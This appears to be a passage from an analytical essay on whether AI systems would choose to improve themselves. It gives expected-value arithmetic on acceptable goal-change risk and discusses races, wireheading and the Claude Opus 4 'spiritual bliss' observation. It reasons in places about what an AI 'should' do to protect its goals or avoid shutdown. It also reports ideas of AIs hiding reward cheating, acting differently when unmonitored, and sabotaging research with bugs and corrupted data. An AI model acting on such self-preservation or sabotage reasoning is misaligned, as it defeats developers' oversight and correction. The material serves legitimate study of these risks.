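A small calculation shows how large a risk an AI should accept. Let the value of staying as it is be 1, measured by its present goals. A successor with the same goals would achieve *m* times as much. With probability *p* the successor's goals change, and what it achieves is then worth nothing to the original AI. The expected value of improving is (1 − *p*)*m*, which is greater than 1 when

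*p* < 1 − 1/*m*.

| How much more the successor would achieve | Highest acceptable risk of changed goals |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |

An AI that values each extra paperclip as much as the last would therefore accept enormous risks for a large enough gain, and also a long series of small risks. If each round of self-improvement brings a 10% gain and a 5% risk of changed goals, the AI would judge every round worth taking. After 49 rounds, the expected value has risen almost ninefold, but the chance that the original goals have survived is 8%.

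An AI with a limited goal would be much more cautious, but only once it is already likely to succeed. Suppose it wants to cure one disease and has a 95% chance of success. If a successor with the same goal would have a 99% chance, the AI should accept a risk of no more than about 4%. If its own chance were 10% and the successor's were 90%, it should accept a risk of up to about 89%.

The acceptable risk also depends on what the changed successor would do. If *m* is 2, the acceptable risk is 50% when a successor with new goals would do nothing for the original AI's goals. It rises to 67% if the successor would still achieve half as much for those goals as the original AI, and drops to 33% if it would do as much harm to them as the original does good.

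The AI could also wait before improving itself. Suppose that *m* is 2 and the risk is 20%, so improving now is worth 1.6. If the AI first found a way to reduce the risk to 1%, improving would be worth 1.98. It should therefore wait, even though improving now is better than never improving. Salib predicts this kind of pause. A complete solution would reduce *p* to zero, and then any improvement with a net benefit would be worth making.

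A rival can make waiting too dangerous. Suppose another AI might overtake this one during the delay and leave it with nothing. Waiting is better only if the chance of that is below 19%. Above that, the AI should take the 20% risk now, much as companies in a race may release systems they would rather test for longer.

Salib hopes AIs could avoid such races more easily than people can. Only a few AIs might be capable of self-improvement, exact copies could predict one another's decisions, and they might prove their intentions by showing each other their code. But to do that, they would have to understand the code, which is part of the problem they have not yet solved.

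The AI's most important rival may be its own developer. Refusing to build a successor protects an AI's goals only if it can also stop everyone else from building one, and the company may build one without its help and then switch it off. If the AI expects this with 90% probability, refusing is worth only 0.1 to it, compared with 1 if it were certain to keep running. It should then help build a successor that would achieve twice as much, as long as the risk of changed goals is below 95%.

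### Satisfied goals, seized rewards and lost interest

An AI might stop growing because it has achieved its goals, not only because it fears they would change. Bostrom, however, considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it will keep checking, and may gather more and more resources to do so.

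This depends heavily on the AI not minding the resources it uses. Suppose it begins with a 1% doubt that it has met its goal, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If it dislikes using electricity enough to run a check only when the gain is at least 0.01 points, it stops after two. A limited goal and a slight preference for saving effort can therefore stop the AI from improving itself further, although neither reliably does so alone.

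An AI might also take direct control of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. Simple systems already find similar shortcuts. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and was rewarded for seeing as few dry ones as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. A superintelligence that could set its own reward to the maximum might have no further reason to do science, make paperclips or deal with people.

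A wireheaded AI might still want to stay switched on. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* says such an agent would care only about what affects its own survival. Suppose it receives the maximum reward every day and has a 1% chance of being shut down each year, so it can expect about 100 years of reward. If more intelligence would help it cut that chance to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000 years. It would then have a strong reason to keep improving, at least until it felt safe.

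An AI might also never try to seize its reward. If training led it to care about tomatoes and not about the reward signal, putting a bucket over its head would not help it. Salib adds that developers tend to discard systems that obviously cheat early in training, which makes an AI that seizes its reward less likely, though a system that hid its cheating might survive.

Finally, an AI could lose interest in the outside world. It might still keep improving itself, because a mind devoted to mathematics or contemplation might want more intelligence for that purpose. It would stop wanting to improve only if it also lost interest in doing anything better than it already could.

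All these motives are forms of Chalmers's disinclination. As with minds that depart, a few exceptions would keep the process going, unless the unwilling AIs stopped the willing ones. Only the AIs that didn't mind the risk would keep improving, and after several generations they would be the most capable. Developers would probably strengthen this effect, since a company that wants better AI will prefer models that help build it.

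### What pairs of models have done

There is little direct evidence about what AI systems choose to do when nobody gives them a task. The best-known observation comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk with little or no direction. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies almost always began discussing consciousness and their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average.

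Most of the conversations later moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not deliberately trained the model to do this. In tests that gave the model a specific, sometimes harmful task or role, it also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations.

A simple explanation for this is that two copies of one model share the same habits, so each tends to encourage what the other has just done. If every message were 10% more spiritual in tone than the one before, the tone would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages. A small tendency, learned from human writing or from training to be warm and thoughtful, could therefore take over a conversation that had no other purpose. This explanation is simpler than seeing the behaviour as an early version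 of the silence in Lem's story.

The experiment also did not offer the models a choice about self-improvement. They had no way to retrain themselves, nothing to gain from becoming more capable, and no successor whose goals they might fear. Sending an empty message at the end of a conversation had no downside for them, and the same model went on answering other users normally. Claude Opus 4 was also far from superintelligent, so even a real preference for silence would be weak evidence about a much more capable system with different training.

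Later models in the same family have done the work people gave them instead of withdrawing. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads part of the company's own AI research. This is no better evidence of what a superintelligence would want, because the models were doing what people had trained and asked them to do.

A better experiment would give capable models a real opportunity to change their own training, vary the risk that doing so would change their goals, and test whether their choices followed the calculation above. Researchers would also have to check whether the models behaved differently when there was no sign of monitoring, since a model that acted to protect its goals might have reason to hide that it was doing so.

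### Who decides at present

For now, AI models' motivations have little effect on whether self-improvement continues. Companies choose the research goals, pay for the chips, start the training runs and decide which model replaces which. If a model refused to help, its developer could retrain it, use another model or have people do the work. A lack of motivation would therefore slow progress at most, and a strong wish to improve would not be enough to start a training run.

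This could change if AI came to do most of the research and people could no longer check it. Salib suggests that AIs unwilling to be replaced might quietly sabotage the work by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing results that led researchers to dead ends. This would be hard to distinguish from diminishing returns, so a company whose progress had stalled might wrongly conclude that the remaining problems were too difficult.
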